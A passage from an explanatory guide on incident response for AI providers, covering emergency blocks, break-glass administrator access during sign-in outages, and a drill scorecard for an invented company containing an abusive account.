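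Each emergency rule should have an owner and a review date. Rules that affect everyone can expire automatically, but a ban on an abusive account should not, because its expiry would let the abuser back in. A person should either lift the ban or make it permanent through the normal process. Microsoft calls lists of blocked inputs a "losing proposition" as a permanent solution because attackers adapt.

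### Reaching the controls when sign-in is down

During the June 2025 outage, people could not log in to Cloudflare's dashboard with a password, a Google account or single sign-on, because each method depended on a service that had failed. An emergency override for disconnecting Cloudflare's device software failed for the same reason. The main programming interface still worked, as did sign-ins that used service tokens or certificates.

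The invented company should therefore keep a tested command that can add a block without the dashboard or the usual sign-in system. An intruder could misuse the credential for this command. The company can reduce the risk by restricting the credential to adding blocks, not removing them, though an intruder could still use it to cause an outage.

Microsoft recommends at least two emergency administrator accounts for Entra. They should not depend on another identity provider and should use a sign-in method, such as a physical security key, that everyday accounts don't use. Administrators should store the keys in separate fireproof safes and exempt the accounts from policies that could block sign-in. Every use should trigger an alert and a later review. Microsoft recommends testing the accounts at least every 90 days and whenever relevant staff change.

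Cloudflare has since created backup routes to 18 important internal services. Previously, only a handful of people could use its emergency routes, which gave access to few tools. On April 7, 2026, more than 200 employees practised using the new ones in a drill.

### Running a drill

The Coalition for Secure AI recommends quarterly discussions of an imagined incident, as well as technical drills in which staff use the controls and time their responses. Microsoft suggests at least one AI-specific discussion exercise a year. Staff at the invented company could work out who has authority to act by discussing an incident, but they would need a technical drill to discover that the deny list doesn't cover the job queue.

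A company's published plans may reveal little about whether it runs exercises. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave Anthropic a score of 50% for its incident procedures, and objected that the company had only promised to develop procedures and run exercises in the future. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) calls for response plans that organisations have tested in practice, with exercises that include both providers and deployers.

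In the example, a drill could use a test account that sends harmless prompts at 5 requests a second. The monitoring system treats a code phrase in each prompt as evidence of abuse. The organiser tells the provider in advance, but not the engineers on call. The account can reach a model by six routes, including the overnight queue, and the engineers have to find and close them all. In a separate part of the drill, the organiser declares the sign-in system unavailable.

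In the illustrative scorecard below, "detect" is the time from the first simulated harmful answer to the alert, "decide" is the time from the alert to the order, "enforce" is the time from the order until it takes effect on the last gateway server, and "verify" is the time from then until every test passes.

| Measure | Target | Result | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to detect | 5 minutes | 12 minutes | No |
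| Time to decide | 5 minutes | 4 minutes | Yes |
| Time to enforce | 30 seconds | 20 seconds | Yes |
| Time to verify | 20 minutes | 26 minutes | No |
| Innocent requests refused | Fewer than 100 | About 900 | No |
| Routes missed by the first block | 0 of 6 | 1 of 6 (the overnight queue) | No |
| Time to reach the controls without normal sign-in | 5 minutes | 14 minutes | No |
| Evidence recovered | All listed records | All except the queue's tool calls | No |

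Before judging the results, an assessor should check the times against the logs, because people remember them poorly under pressure. The assessor should also confirm that the engineers didn't know about the drill in advance, since a warning would make the detection time meaningless.

The company easily meets Microsoft's standard of having at least one containment action ready within 60 minutes of declaring an incident. But that standard is too loose for an account that sends 5 harmful requests a second.

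The account got 5,000 simulated harmful answers by the earlier exposure formula, including about 100 already in progress when the block took effect. The queue then ran for another ten minutes at 2 requests a second, adding 1,200 for a total of 6,200. Slow detection accounted for 3,600 of these, so faster monitoring would help most. Meeting the five-minute detection target would have prevented 2,100.

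The missed queue is still the most serious failure, because it could have kept running all night if nobody had tested it. Verification took six minutes too long partly because the team found and closed that route. An assessor shouldn't penalise the team heavily for the delay, or the next team may be tempted to stop testing early.

An engineer blocked all 900 innocent requests by mistakenly entering the client's ID instead of the account's, which cut off the whole client for three minutes. A confirmation screen showing how many people a rule will affect could prevent this mistake. If the scorecard didn't count innocent requests that were blocked, the company could have improved its times by blocking everyone.

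The assessor would probably conclude that the gateway block works but the company isn't ready to rely on it. The company should fix the queue and its missing records, add the confirmation screen and make the emergency credentials easier to reach. It should then repeat those parts of the drill within a month, using a different hidden route so the engineers can't pass by remembering the last one.
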